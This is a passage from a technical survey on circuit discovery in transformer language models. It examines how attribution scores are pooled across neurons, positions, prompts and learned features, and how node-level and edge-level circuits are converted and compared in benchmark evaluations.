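Head A has opposite effects at the two positions, so they nearly cancel if the positions are merged first. In head D, two neurons have opposite effects at the same position, so merging the neurons first cancels them and removes the head. Merging positions first ranks B and D highest among the heads, while merging neurons first recovers the heads in the reference circuit. The example does not specify how M's twenty units are divided between neurons and positions, so we can't calculate M's scores under these rules.

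Both results always lie between the absolute value of the full signed sum and the sum of all absolute scores. Head A reaches the lower limit (1) with one order and the upper limit (10) with the other. Head D does the reverse, with limits of 0 and 7.

Merging neurons first usually makes more sense for attention heads, because the signed sum at each position does not depend on the coordinates used for the head's activation. If positions are merged first, the neuron totals do depend on those coordinates, so the rotation described earlier would reduce head D's score from 7 to zero.

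The analyst must make this choice before the positions are discarded. If a method returns only one score per neuron for the whole prompt, the analyst can still sum those scores or take their absolute values, but cannot recover head A's two position totals. Edge attribution patching avoids this problem within each position, because the product of the activation change and the gradient already sums over the coordinates.

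### Merging after the search

Merging positions too early can also make a method miss a component entirely. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces circuits of learned features in text-to-image models. It starts with one feature at one position and searches backwards for earlier features that affect it. A full search would take too much computation, so *DifFRACT* allows at most 1,000 backward passes and expands the most influential features first.

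In Mazur and colleagues' main model, the image has 1,024 positions and the text has 512. The same feature can therefore appear many times, and a graph for an image feature typically has about 10,000 nodes. After the search, they add each feature's signed scores over all positions, which leaves about one twelfth as many nodes for image targets and one sixth as many for text targets.

They merge positions only after the search because features whose position scores cancel might otherwise never enter the graph. Suppose a feature contributes +4 to the target at one position and −4 at another. If the positions are separate, the search can find both contributions and trace their causes. Merging first would give a total of zero, which is below the threshold for including a feature.

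Merging positions later does not guarantee that the feature is kept. Mazur and colleagues then keep only the features in the merged graph that account for 80% of the estimated influence within the image or text. If a feature's contributions cancel, merging weakens its connection, so this step may remove it even though the search found it. It can survive if it also affects the target through other features.

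Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that merging can hide cancellation, but say it does not seem to be the main limitation for the targets they studied. They base this on inspecting the graphs, and do not report how much of the score cancelled. They also keep a map of each feature's activation at every position. For the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the map shows that the features for "left" respond to the phrase about the house. Such a map can show where a feature is active, but not whether it contributes positively to the target at one position and negatively at another.

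Researchers may also drop positions when comparing circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses PEAP to study how language models rate text. It finds circuits with separate positions, then ignores the positions when measuring how much the circuits for different tasks overlap, so an edge counts as shared even if two tasks use it at different tokens. This is a reasonable way to test whether the tasks use the same components, but it does not show that those components do the same job at corresponding places in the prompts.

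### Combining scores from different prompts

Scores can cancel between prompts too, even if every position remains separate. Kramár and colleagues measured this for IOI with a cancellation ratio. If $I_x$ is a component's effect on prompt pair $x$, the ratio is

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x I_x\right|}{\sum_x |I_x|}.$$

The measure of cancellation between prompts is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. The 7–13% loss in Pythia is the same kind of measure, applied to positions instead of prompts. Kramár and colleagues report that cancellation between prompts is frequent, but they did not test how much it harms the search for important components.

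AtP\* takes absolute values before averaging over prompts, which avoids this cancellation but changes what the score estimates. AtP\* defines a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but estimates the average absolute effect. A component that raises the metric by 4 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 4 on the other half contributes 0 by the first measure and 4 by the second.

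The choice makes sense because Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to test first with exact patching. A false positive only adds some computation, but a false negative may mean that nobody tests an important component. If the estimates alone determine the circuit, however, false positives stay in it.

As in sums over neurons, taking absolute values also prevents random variation from averaging out. Suppose a component has no average effect, but its scores vary between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma$. With 500 independent, normally distributed scores, the signed average is expected to be about $0.036\sigma$ in size. The average absolute score is about $0.8\sigma$, which is 22 times as large. Adding more prompts shrinks only the signed average.

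Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts helps to find components whose effects change sign, but it can hide weak, consistent effects. For example, a component with an average effect of $0.1\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across prompts, stands out in the signed average over 500 prompts. Its average absolute score is only about $0.004\sigma$ higher than that of a component with no average effect, while the sampling error is about $0.027\sigma$.

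Signed averages remain in use. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies how protein language models detect repeated sequences, averages each component's scores over 500 prompt pairs, then ranks the components by the absolute values of those averages. The paper repeats the process with five random samples of the data to test whether the results are stable, but a component whose positive and negative effects cancel in every sample could be missed each time.

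Sometimes the prompt pairs cause the cancellation. In Feldhus and colleagues' experiments, the original prompt deserves the higher rating in half of the pairs and the lower rating in the other half. A component that helps the model distinguish good text from bad tends to have scores with opposite signs in the two halves, so a plain signed average could cancel them out. Feldhus and colleagues correct for the direction of each pair before combining the scores. When researchers know why the signs differ, a correction like this can prevent cancellation while still letting random variation average out.

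## How are learned features assigned to heads and layers?

A neuron in a head's output belongs to that head, but a learned feature may not belong to a single head if its autoencoder was trained on a whole attention layer or on the residual stream. An analyst then has to decide which head gets each feature's score, or how to divide the score among several heads, before aggregating by sum, maximum or count.

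### Features with a single owner

A feature is easiest to assign to a head when every head has its own autoencoder. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) trains one on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, so each feature describes only one head. This is unusual, and *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that no existing collection of autoencoders had a separate one for each head. MLP features can also be assigned to a single layer if each MLP has its own transcoder, a network that predicts the MLP's output from its input through sparse features. Mazur and colleagues train one for each MLP they study.

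Separate autoencoders have a drawback, because some features seem to be spread across several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small units to replace each attention layer, with each unit writing in a single direction. About 25% of these units drew on several of the original heads. One unit in Pythia-160M, which predicts a repeated "you", corresponded almost equally to heads 0 and 7 in layer 5. Separate autoencoders would probably learn this unit as two weaker features, and a cut-off might remove both.

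In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues more directly measured the drawbacks of limiting each feature to one head. They trained one set of features that move information between positions using a learned mixture of a layer's heads, and another set in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features were harder to interpret. They describe these results as preliminary.

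### Dividing a feature among the heads of a layer

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder per attention layer so that a feature could span several heads. They join the activation vectors of all the heads in a layer into one long vector. Because they do this before the output matrix mixes the heads together, each head still has its own coordinates. The direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, a column of the decoder matrix, therefore consists of one slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature, and the head's share is

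$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

These shares are the same for every prompt. Kissane and colleagues also split a feature's activation on a particular prompt. Let $z_k$ be the activation vector of head $k$, and $w_{i,k}$ the matching slice of the feature's encoder weights. Leaving out bias terms, the feature's activation before the non-linear function is

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k w_{i,k}^{\mathsf{T}} z_k,$$

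and each term is one head's contribution.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a feature's decoder slices have length 0.8 in one head, 0.6 in another and zero elsewhere, giving decoder shares of 57% and 43%. On one prompt, the heads contribute +1 and +5 to the activation, so the head with the smaller decoder share accounts for five sixths of it. On another prompt, they contribute +4 and −3, and dividing by their total of 1 gives shares of 400% and −300%. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) face the same problem when they divide credit among a model's components in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, and they limit how small the denominator can become.

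For a circuit for a specific task, the contributions on the task's prompts seem more relevant than fixed decoder shares. But they only show why a feature became active. A head can contribute most of a feature's activation even if the feature has no effect on the answer, so the feature also needs an attribution score.

Another weakness of decoder shares is that they depend on how a head's weights are scaled. Doubling a head's value vectors and halving its output matrix leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it doubles the head's slice of every feature direction. In the example, doubling the slice of length 0.6 would raise that head's share from 43% to 60%. Measuring each slice after it has passed through the head's output matrix would remove this dependence. Rotating the head's coordinates does not change the length of a slice, though it can change an absolute sum over neurons.

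Kissane and colleagues used the decoder shares to list the ten features most closely associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two jobs. For example, head 2 in layer 10 had features for copying digits and for completing web addresses. In separate tests, removing this head impaired each behaviour more than removing any other head in the layer. Most of a head's strongest features may therefore be unrelated to the task under study, even if the head belongs in the circuit.

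### Features learned across layers

An analyst who assigns residual-stream features to the layer they were read from may credit a late layer with information that an earlier layer wrote. For example, a feature found after layer 10 may represent information that a head wrote in layer 3. Autoencoders at several layers may also each learn a version of the same feature, and the analyst would then count that information several times.

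Some features may not fit into a single layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder jointly on the value vectors of attention layers 4 and 10 in an 18-layer model. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. Such a feature can be divided among the heads in both layers according to the lengths of its decoder slices, so assigning it to one layer would discard the other layer's share.

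Another option is to assign edges between features to heads, instead of the features themselves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this for attribution graphs, whose nodes are features active on a single prompt and whose edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another. They train autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Consider a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$, directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, and positions $p_s$ and $p_t$. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

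$$\sum_h a_s a_t \left(v_t^{\mathsf{T}} O_h V_h v_s\right) A_h(p_s, p_t).$$

Here $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the value and output matrices of head $h$, and $A_h(p_s, p_t)$ is its attention from the target's position to the source's position. Each term is one head's signed contribution to the edge. The rest of the edge passes through the MLP or stays in the residual stream.

The division is this simple only between adjacent layers. Across several layers, information can pass through one head after another. If each layer has 12 heads and information can also skip any layer, there are $13^5$ (about 371,000) routes across five layers. Having features at every layer limits each edge to one step.

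Kamath and colleagues tested some of the resulting head selections by intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about "Aunt Sally" by repeating "Sally" after the second "Aunt". The researchers selected the heads with large shares of the relevant edges, typically 3–10% of all heads, and altered a feature for the names of aunts and uncles only where it influenced these heads' attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names instead. When the researchers also froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their patterns can change, so the number of heads needed depends partly on how the intervention treats these backup heads.

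### The part that features leave out

An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction is an error vector, $\varepsilon$, which contains everything the features don't capture. Kissane and colleagues measured its importance by replacing an attention layer's output with the reconstruction and comparing the damage with the damage from setting the output to zero. In GPT-2 small, using the reconstruction did 1% as much damage as zeroing the output in layer 0, but 24% as much in layer 8.

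If the autoencoder uses all the heads of a layer, as theirs does, the error has a slice for each head too. Let $\delta_k$ be the change in head $k$'s activation between the two prompts, $g_k$ the gradient of the metric, and $\Delta f_i$ the change in the activation of feature $i$. The change in the head's activation is the sum of the changes in its features and its error, so

$$g_k^{\mathsf{T}}\delta_k = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, g_k^{\mathsf{T}} d_{i,k} + g_k^{\mathsf{T}}\Delta\varepsilon_k.$$

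The left side is the head's ordinary attribution score. Each term in the sum is the part of one feature's score that belongs to this head, so splitting the scores this way needs no decoder shares. It also keeps information that a single score per feature loses. If a feature scores +2 through one head and −2 through another, its total is zero, and splitting that total by decoder shares gives both heads zero.

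The equation also means that using learned features does not change the head's total score. The features describe what the head carries. An analyst who only wants to rank whole heads can get the same total from attribution patching, without an autoencoder. If the analyst uses features but leaves out the error, the result will differ from a ranking based on that total, and a head whose role falls mostly into the error may disappear from the ranking.

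Researchers treat the error in several ways. Kissane and colleagues left it in place when they removed features one at a time on the IOI task, so each measurement showed the effect of a single feature. Three features in layer 5 mattered most. They seemed to respond to a repeated name according to whether its earlier occurrence came before or after "and". To test this without an autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and surrounding text but kept the earlier occurrence on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. These results support the description of the features, but they don't establish which heads carried them, because the test replaced the outputs of whole layers.

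Mazur and colleagues give the error its own nodes in the graph, one for each layer and stream (image or text), and never prune them. When Kamath and colleagues used features of attention or MLP outputs, errors became large enough to dominate the graph. They chose residual-stream features mainly for this reason, although these make it harder to trace effects through MLPs.

### Counting features to select heads

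*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) is an early attempt to turn learned features directly into a list of heads without attribution scores. The method starts with 250 positive prompts that require the circuit and 250 similar negative prompts that have no correct answer. For the IOI task, the negative prompts replace the repeated name with a third name.

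They record every head's output and average it over the positions of the prompt. Averaging dilutes the signal from a head that acts at only one token, and the method cannot recover where the head acted. They then train a single autoencoder on the outputs from just ten prompts. It has 200 features, fewer than the 768 dimensions of a head's output in GPT-2 small, so it compresses the data. All heads share these features, but the autoencoder encodes each head's output separately, so every activation belongs to one head.

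For each head and prompt, they keep only the number of the most active feature, which they call a code. If $P_h$ is the set of codes that head $h$ produces on the positive prompts and $N_h$ the set it produces on the negative prompts, the head's score is the number of codes found only on positive prompts:

$$u_h = |P_h \setminus N_h|.$$

A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and heads with values above a threshold $\theta$ enter the circuit. The softmax preserves the ranking, so it has no effect on AUROC, but it stretches the differences between heads, so that three extra codes multiply a head's value by about 20.

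This count measures the variety of a head's outputs more than their importance. Suppose one head produces the same code on all 250 positive prompts and never on a negative one. It separates the two groups perfectly but scores only 1. A head that produces 20 different codes, each on just one positive prompt and no negative ones, scores 20. A code that appears on every positive prompt also isn't counted if it appears on even one negative prompt. O'Neill and Bui recognised that some heads have many different outputs, and tried dividing the count by the total number of codes. This slightly lowered AUROC on two tasks and slightly raised it on the third.

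For each pair of heads, the "edge-level" variant counts the pairs of codes that the two heads produce on the same positive prompt but never together on a negative one. It ranks all pairs of heads by this count and keeps the top half, which is 5,148 of the 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small. Each remaining pair adds one point to each of its heads, and a softmax and threshold then select heads as before. The result is a list of heads rather than edges, which makes the comparison with edge-level ACDC scores questionable.

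O'Neill and Bui compared both variants with ACDC and two pruning methods. Head importance score pruning (HISP) multiplies the change in a head's output by the gradient and averages the absolute values over prompts, much like attribution patching of whole heads. Subnetwork probing (SP) learns a mask over the model's components. For each baseline, the table gives the higher of the AUROCs from two kinds of ablation.

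| Task and variant | ACDC | HISP | SP | Feature codes, fixed settings | Feature codes, tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, node-level | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.854 |
| Greater-Than, node-level | 0.783 | 0.631 | 0.811 | 0.832 | 0.821 |
| Docstring, node-level | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.915 | 0.945 |
| IOI, "edge-level" | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 | 0.840 | 0.863 |
| Greater-Than, "edge-level" | 0.491 | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.856 | 0.963 |
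| Docstring, "edge-level" | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

With tuned settings, counting codes has a higher AUROC than all three baselines in every row, but tuning by AUROC requires knowing the reference circuit. With fixed settings, ACDC and SP do better than counting codes on the docstring task. The node-level lead on Greater-Than (0.021) is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.058), and so is the edge-level lead over HISP on IOI. Counting codes has its clearest advantage at the node level on IOI.

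The autoencoder may also contribute less than these results suggest. O'Neill and Bui measured the difference between each head's average output on positive and negative prompts, without any learned features. With about 500 prompts, the size of this difference gave an AUROC of roughly 0.80–0.85 on IOI and Greater-Than. The AUROC was lower with only ten prompts, but on the docstring task adding prompts lowered it. Much of the signal seems to come from the choice of prompts. Replacing the negative Greater-Than prompts with unrelated sentences also lowered the feature method's AUROC considerably.

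They report an AUROC of 1 on four models compiled with Tracr, but this test was much easier because the negative examples directly marked which parts belonged to the circuit. A compiled model has no negative prompts that switch its circuit off, so they created negative examples by setting the relevant attention vectors to zero and adding noise to the irrelevant ones.

### High AUROC with low precision

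To obtain a specific circuit, O'Neill and Bui chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On IOI this selected 40 heads, while the reference circuit has 26, so at least 14 count as false positives and precision is at most 26/40, or 65%. On Greater-Than it selected 29 heads against nine in the reference, so at least 20 count as false positives and precision is at most 9/29, or 31%.

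F1 could be at most 0.79 on IOI and 0.47 on Greater-Than. The threshold was already the best available by F1, so a stricter one would not have solved the problem. It would have removed too many correct heads along with the wrong ones.

AUROC can be high despite such low precision because most heads lie outside the circuit, as 135 of the 144 heads do in Greater-Than. Suppose the method's 29 heads include all nine correct ones, but the 20 wrong heads all score higher. Each correct head still scores above the 115 heads that the method left out, so the AUROC is 115/135, or 0.85, even though precision is only 31%.

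By the same calculation, IOI precision was probably below its upper limit of 65%. If the 40 selected heads included all 26 in the reference, the AUROC would be at least 104/118, or 0.88. The reported values are between 0.84 and 0.863, so the method probably missed some of the 26, although the 40 heads may come from a run with an unusually high AUROC.

Selecting heads at random would give an average precision of 18% on IOI and 6% on Greater-Than, so the method may do several times better than chance. Some of the extra heads may also contribute to the task. With the other heads' activations taken from corrupted prompts, the 29-head Greater-Than circuit put 76.5 percentage points more probability on correct years than on incorrect ones, compared with 71.3 for the reference and 77.0 for the full model. However, a larger circuit has an advantage in this test. On IOI, the 40-head circuit had a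 logit difference of 3.62, close to the full model's 3.55, while the smaller reference reached 4.11.

The top of a ranking can be much more precise than a large selection. *Beyond Patching* ranks the same 144 heads on IOI without learned features. Its top ten heads all belong to the 26-head reference, as do the top ten from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Both lists have 100% precision but only 38% recall.

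### Later comparisons with heads found by other methods

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) used autoencoder features to find heads in a small two-layer model that translates requests into database queries. They trained autoencoders on attention and MLP activations, selected the features relevant to the task, and mapped them to heads. For comparison, they also ran edge attribution patching and selected every head connected to at least one consistently important edge. This second list is not a known circuit, so agreement between the two lists does not show that either is correct.

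Harrasse and colleagues report that their feature circuits overlap more with the edge-based circuits than random circuits do. But the lists of heads give a mixed picture. The feature method selected heads only in layer 0, which has 16, so chance overlap within that layer is high:

| Model trained on | Tested on | Heads from features | Layer-0 heads from edges | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
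| Basic queries | Basic queries | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Aggregation queries | Basic queries | 10 | 12 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Aggregation queries | Aggregation queries | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.25 |

In the first row, seven of the nine heads also appear in the edge-based list, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The overlap in the other rows is slightly below chance. For the model trained on aggregation queries, the feature method selected the same ten heads for both tasks, while the edge-based list changed. The features may identify generally active heads more than heads that matter for one kind of query. The feature method also has low recall when measured against the edge-based lists, because those lists include six to eight heads in layer 1.

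Chen and colleagues tested their method against a known circuit, although their graph consists of the model's own components instead of learned features. They start at a known head and divide its credit among earlier components in proportion to their contributions, separately for the head's query, key and value. On 100 IOI prompts, they checked whether the connections Wang and colleagues had described ranked near the top.

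S-inhibition heads appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries every time, with a median rank of 1, and among the inputs to the name movers' keys 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. This matches the original account, in which S-inhibition heads influence the queries. For the other connections, the expected kind of head appeared at least 95% of the time, with a median rank of 3 or better.

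These figures measure whether the right kind of head appears, given a correct starting point. They don't count the wrong heads that also appear, so they give little information about precision. Chen and colleagues left out of the ranking layer 0, whose components received high credit on every prompt, even those that didn't involve the task.

Comparing against control prompts helped identify some of these false positives. When Chen and colleagues removed the task from the prompts, the known heads in layers 2–6 appeared among the inputs 30–70 percentage points less often, while the frequency of other high-scoring components fell by at most 19 points. In layers 7 and 8, however, the frequency of the known heads fell by only about 15 points, so this test would not reliably separate them from the others.

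## What changes when nodes are turned into edges, or edges into nodes?

In the running example, the mean absolute score correctly selects heads A and B. If A is in an earlier layer than B, this doesn't show whether B uses A's output. Pooling the scores of neurons, positions or features only gives scores for nodes, but many reference circuits are lists of edges, and some benchmarks measure a circuit's size in edges. Researchers therefore often have to turn selected nodes into edges. They have to turn edges into nodes to compare a method that returns edges with a published list of heads.

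### A node's score is the sum of its edges' scores

With attribution patching, the two kinds of score have an exact relationship. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the score uses the gradient at $v$'s input, while node attribution uses the gradient at $u$'s own output. A component affects the metric only through the later components that read its output from the residual stream, and through the model's final output. By the chain rule, the gradient at $u$'s output is the sum of the gradients at all these destinations, so

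$$\hat{\Delta}_u = (z_u^* - z_u)^{\mathsf{T}}\,\nabla_{z_u} M = (z_u^* - z_u)^{\mathsf{T}}\sum_v \nabla_v M = \sum_v \hat{\Delta}_{u \to v}.$$

Edge scores can cancel when they are summed into a node score, just as neuron scores can. A head with two outgoing edges that score +6 and −5 gets a node score of +1, so it ranks below a head whose only non-zero edge scores +2. Ranking edges by absolute value would put both of the first head's edges above the second head's edge.

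The sum does not determine the separate edge scores, so any rule for turning nodes into edges depends on an assumption about which of a node's connections matter.

### Keeping every edge between selected nodes

Conmy and colleagues faced this problem when they compared ACDC, which selects edges, with subnetwork probing (SP) and head importance score pruning (HISP), which select nodes. For SP and HISP, they counted the edges between all pairs of nodes that the method kept. As the cut-off for nodes falls, an edge enters the circuit when the lower-scoring of its two nodes does. The rule therefore gives each edge the score

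$$S(u \to v) = \min(S_u, S_v).$$

Suppose a reference circuit has ten heads, numbered 1 to 10, each in a later layer than the one before. Twelve edges join them. Nine connect each head to the next, and the other three are 1→3, 4→6 and 7→9. If a method finds exactly these ten heads and we keep every edge from an earlier head to a later one, we get 45 edges. Edge recall is 100%, but edge precision is only 12/45, or 27%.

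For $n$ heads in different layers with $m$ true edges between them, connecting every pair gives an edge precision of $2m/(n(n-1))$. If the average number of true edges per head stays the same, doubling the number of heads roughly halves precision.

Errors in the list of heads also produce larger errors in the edges. One wrong head in an eleventh layer adds ten false edges. If a method finds only seven of the ten heads, 21 of the 45 pairs remain, so edge recall averages 47% over all possible choices of seven.

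| Result | Node precision | Node recall | Edge precision | Edge recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten heads, every edge between them | 100% | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| The ten heads plus a wrong one, every edge between them | 91% | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| Seven of the ten heads, every edge between them (average) | 100% | 70% | 27% | 47% |
| Five true edges that share no head | 100% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
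| Five wrong edges that cover the same ten heads | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The loss of precision is smaller when the reference is dense. Conmy and colleagues' IOI reference connects whole groups of heads, so it already contains many of the edges that the rule adds. In their graph of GPT-2 small, 1,848 edges connect the 26 IOI heads, the 12 MLPs, the input and the output. The reference contains 1,041 of these edges, so a method that found exactly the right nodes would have an edge precision of 56%.

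Its AUROC would still be about 0.99, because the 807 wrong edges are only 2.5% of all edges outside the reference. Conmy and colleagues draw their curves pessimistically, as if the wrong edges in every batch came first, but this would lower it only to 0.97. The conversion alone cannot explain the AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84 that SP and HISP have for IOI edges, so they must also have ranked some nodes wrongly.

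The docstring reference is much sparser, with 37 edges. A method that returned the 464-edge version, which supposedly has all connections between the original study's eight heads, would have a precision of at most 8%.

However, 464 seems too high for connections among eight heads. The counting method behind the reported total of 1,377 edges for the whole model gives only 126 edges between these heads, the input and the output. Counting all edges that leave the input and the eight heads, including those to other heads, plus the links inside the eight heads, gives 465. The 464 edges may therefore include many connections to heads outside the circuit. With 126 edges, precision could reach 29%.

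### Node and edge results for the same methods

Conmy and colleagues consider node scoring less appropriate for ACDC, but fairer to SP and HISP because these methods operate on nodes. They calculated AUROC for both nodes and edges. The table gives the results when the methods use KL divergence to limit changes in the model's output distribution and replace activations with those from a contrasting prompt.

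| Task | ACDC, edges | ACDC, nodes | SP, edges | SP, nodes | HISP, edges | HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.805 | 0.881 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.693 | 0.642 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.823 | 0.842 | 0.789 | 0.668 |

ACDC ranks first, SP second and HISP third on every task, for both edges and nodes. Scoring nodes instead of edges raises HISP's AUROC on the docstring task but lowers it on the other two. One possible reason is that edge scoring gives more weight to nodes with many connections. An MLP counts once in a list of nodes but belongs to many edges, so a method that ranks MLPs well and heads badly may score higher on edges.

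The ranking of methods is less stable when they optimise the task's own metric, such as the logit difference, as in the baseline results for O'Neill and Bui's feature codes. On IOI, HISP then has the highest AUROC of the three methods for edges and the lowest for nodes, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about it from the same runs.

The comparison is cleaner in the two compiled Tracr models, because their circuits are known exactly. With activations from a contrasting input, all three methods were better at identifying the right nodes than the right edges in both models, as measured by AUROC. On the program that computes the fraction of tokens equal to "x", HISP scored 0.679 for edges and 0.909 for nodes, and SP scored 0.525 for edges and 0.818 for nodes.

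### Reducing edges to nodes

The usual way to turn edges into nodes is to include every node that touches at least one selected edge. This is another any-member rule, and it can hide both missing and incorrect connections.

In the ten-head example, the edges 1→2, 3→4, 5→6, 7→8 and 9→10 are all correct and together include every head, so node recall is 100% even though the method found only five of the 12 true edges. The edges 1→6, 2→7, 3→8, 4→9 and 5→10 also include every head, so they get the same perfect node scores, although none of them is correct.

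Every path in both lists is only one edge long. For example, head 1 can influence head 2 in the first list, but that influence goes no further. A list of nodes does not show this problem.

Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC for their Pythia experiments partly because edge attribution patching scores each edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working circuit. With the same number of edges in Pythia-1.4B, ACDC's circuits averaged 0.88 accuracy, while those from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients averaged 0.02. To reach half the full model's accuracy, the attribution method needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC, depending on the model. Disconnected edges are a plausible cause, but the methods also chose rather different edges. In the largest model, the two circuits shared only 28% of their combined edges.

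Mueller and colleagues had less trouble with disconnected edges in MIB. They usually took the highest-scoring edges without checking for paths. Only information flow routes, a method that scores an edge by how similar the source's output is to the destination's input, without any patching, needed circuits to be built step by step from the output. The results may differ from those on Pythia because of the tasks or the measure, since MIB uses logit differences, which can show partial success even when the model's top answer is wrong.

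Converting edges to nodes can also make two circuits look more alike. Merullo and colleagues, as cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that the circuits for IOI and a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of their attention heads. If 78% of one circuit's heads are shared and its edges are spread evenly among its heads, about 61% of its edges join two shared heads. Only those edges can appear in both circuits, so the edge overlap is at most about 61% and may be much lower.

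### Counting part of a node as part of its edges

MIB compares circuits made of edges, whole nodes and neurons, so Mueller and colleagues needed one measure of size for all of them. They treat including a node as equivalent to including all its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of a node's neurons, each outgoing edge counts in proportion:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}.$$

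Here $N_u$ is the set of neurons in component $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. If a circuit includes 192 of the 768 neurons in a component with 40 outgoing edges, the component adds $40 \times 192/768 = 10$ edges to the circuit's size. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives the circuit's size as a percentage.

Under this count, an early component adds many more edges to a circuit than a late one. In Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small, which counts connections to a head's query, key and value separately, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges and a head in the last layer has two. The first-layer head accounts for 1.2% of the graph's edges. MIB tests circuits at ten sizes, the smallest of which are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of all edges, so the head would not fit in a circuit of any of these four sizes.

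A single whole component could exceed the edge limit, which left several of the smallest circuits empty. Mueller and colleagues therefore ran node attribution on neurons. In a component with 40 outgoing edges and 768 neurons, each neuron adds only 0.05 edges.

Two circuits with the same weighted size can contain very different amounts of the computation. In a component with 768 neurons and 40 destinations, eight neurons count as 0.42 edges, less than one ordinary edge. If those eight neurons carry nearly all of the component's effect, they still deliver it to all 40 destinations. If the effect is spread evenly over all 768 neurons, they deliver about 1% of it.

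*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopts this benchmark's weighted edge count and faithfulness measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the benchmark to test RelP, an alternative to integrated gradients, for scoring both nodes and edges. How nodes are converted into edges therefore affects these later evaluations as well as the original comparison.

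### Node and edge attribution on a known circuit

For the small transformer that they trained to implement a known IOI circuit, Mueller and colleagues report AUROC over edges for every method, including those that score nodes:

| Method | AUROC over edges |
|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 |
| Node attribution, single gradient | 0.30 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.62 |
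| Edge attribution, single gradient | 0.73–0.78 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients | 0.71 or 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 |

The range for single-gradient edge attribution covers three kinds of ablation, and the two values with integrated gradients come from different ways of averaging the gradient. These results are the same in the April 2025 preprint and its June revision. Mueller and colleagues published the benchmark at ICML that July. The abstract places attribution methods among the best for finding circuits, but doesn't distinguish between nodes and edges.

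An AUROC over edges requires a score for every edge. The size rule suggests that each edge inherits its source node's score, but the benchmark's definition of AUROC doesn't specify this. Node attribution ran on neurons, so their scores also had to be combined before an edge could inherit a single score. A signed sum, an absolute sum and a maximum could each have ranked the edges differently.

Inheritance would limit AUROC even if the node scores were perfect. Suppose every node with at least one true outgoing edge gets the same high score, and all other nodes get zero. If $F$ is the share of wrong edges that leave the high-scoring nodes, then

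$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{F}{2}.$$

If half of the wrong edges leave the source nodes, a perfect list of those nodes would give an AUROC of 0.75, no better than ordinary edge attribution.

Such ties pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they cannot explain the value of 0.30. A score that low means true edges usually ranked below wrong ones. Exact edge patching did slightly worse, although it needed no conversion from nodes. The signs of the scores may have contributed, because ranking by signed value puts edges with strong negative effects at the bottom. Mueller and colleagues rank by signed value for one of their faithfulness measures and by absolute value for the other, but don't specify which they used for AUROC.

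The quality of the gradient estimate also matters a great deal. Integrated gradients raised the AUROC of node attribution from 0.30 to 0.62, a larger gain than the remaining gap to the best edge result, 0.81. The low score for simple node attribution is therefore not good evidence that nodes are the wrong unit.

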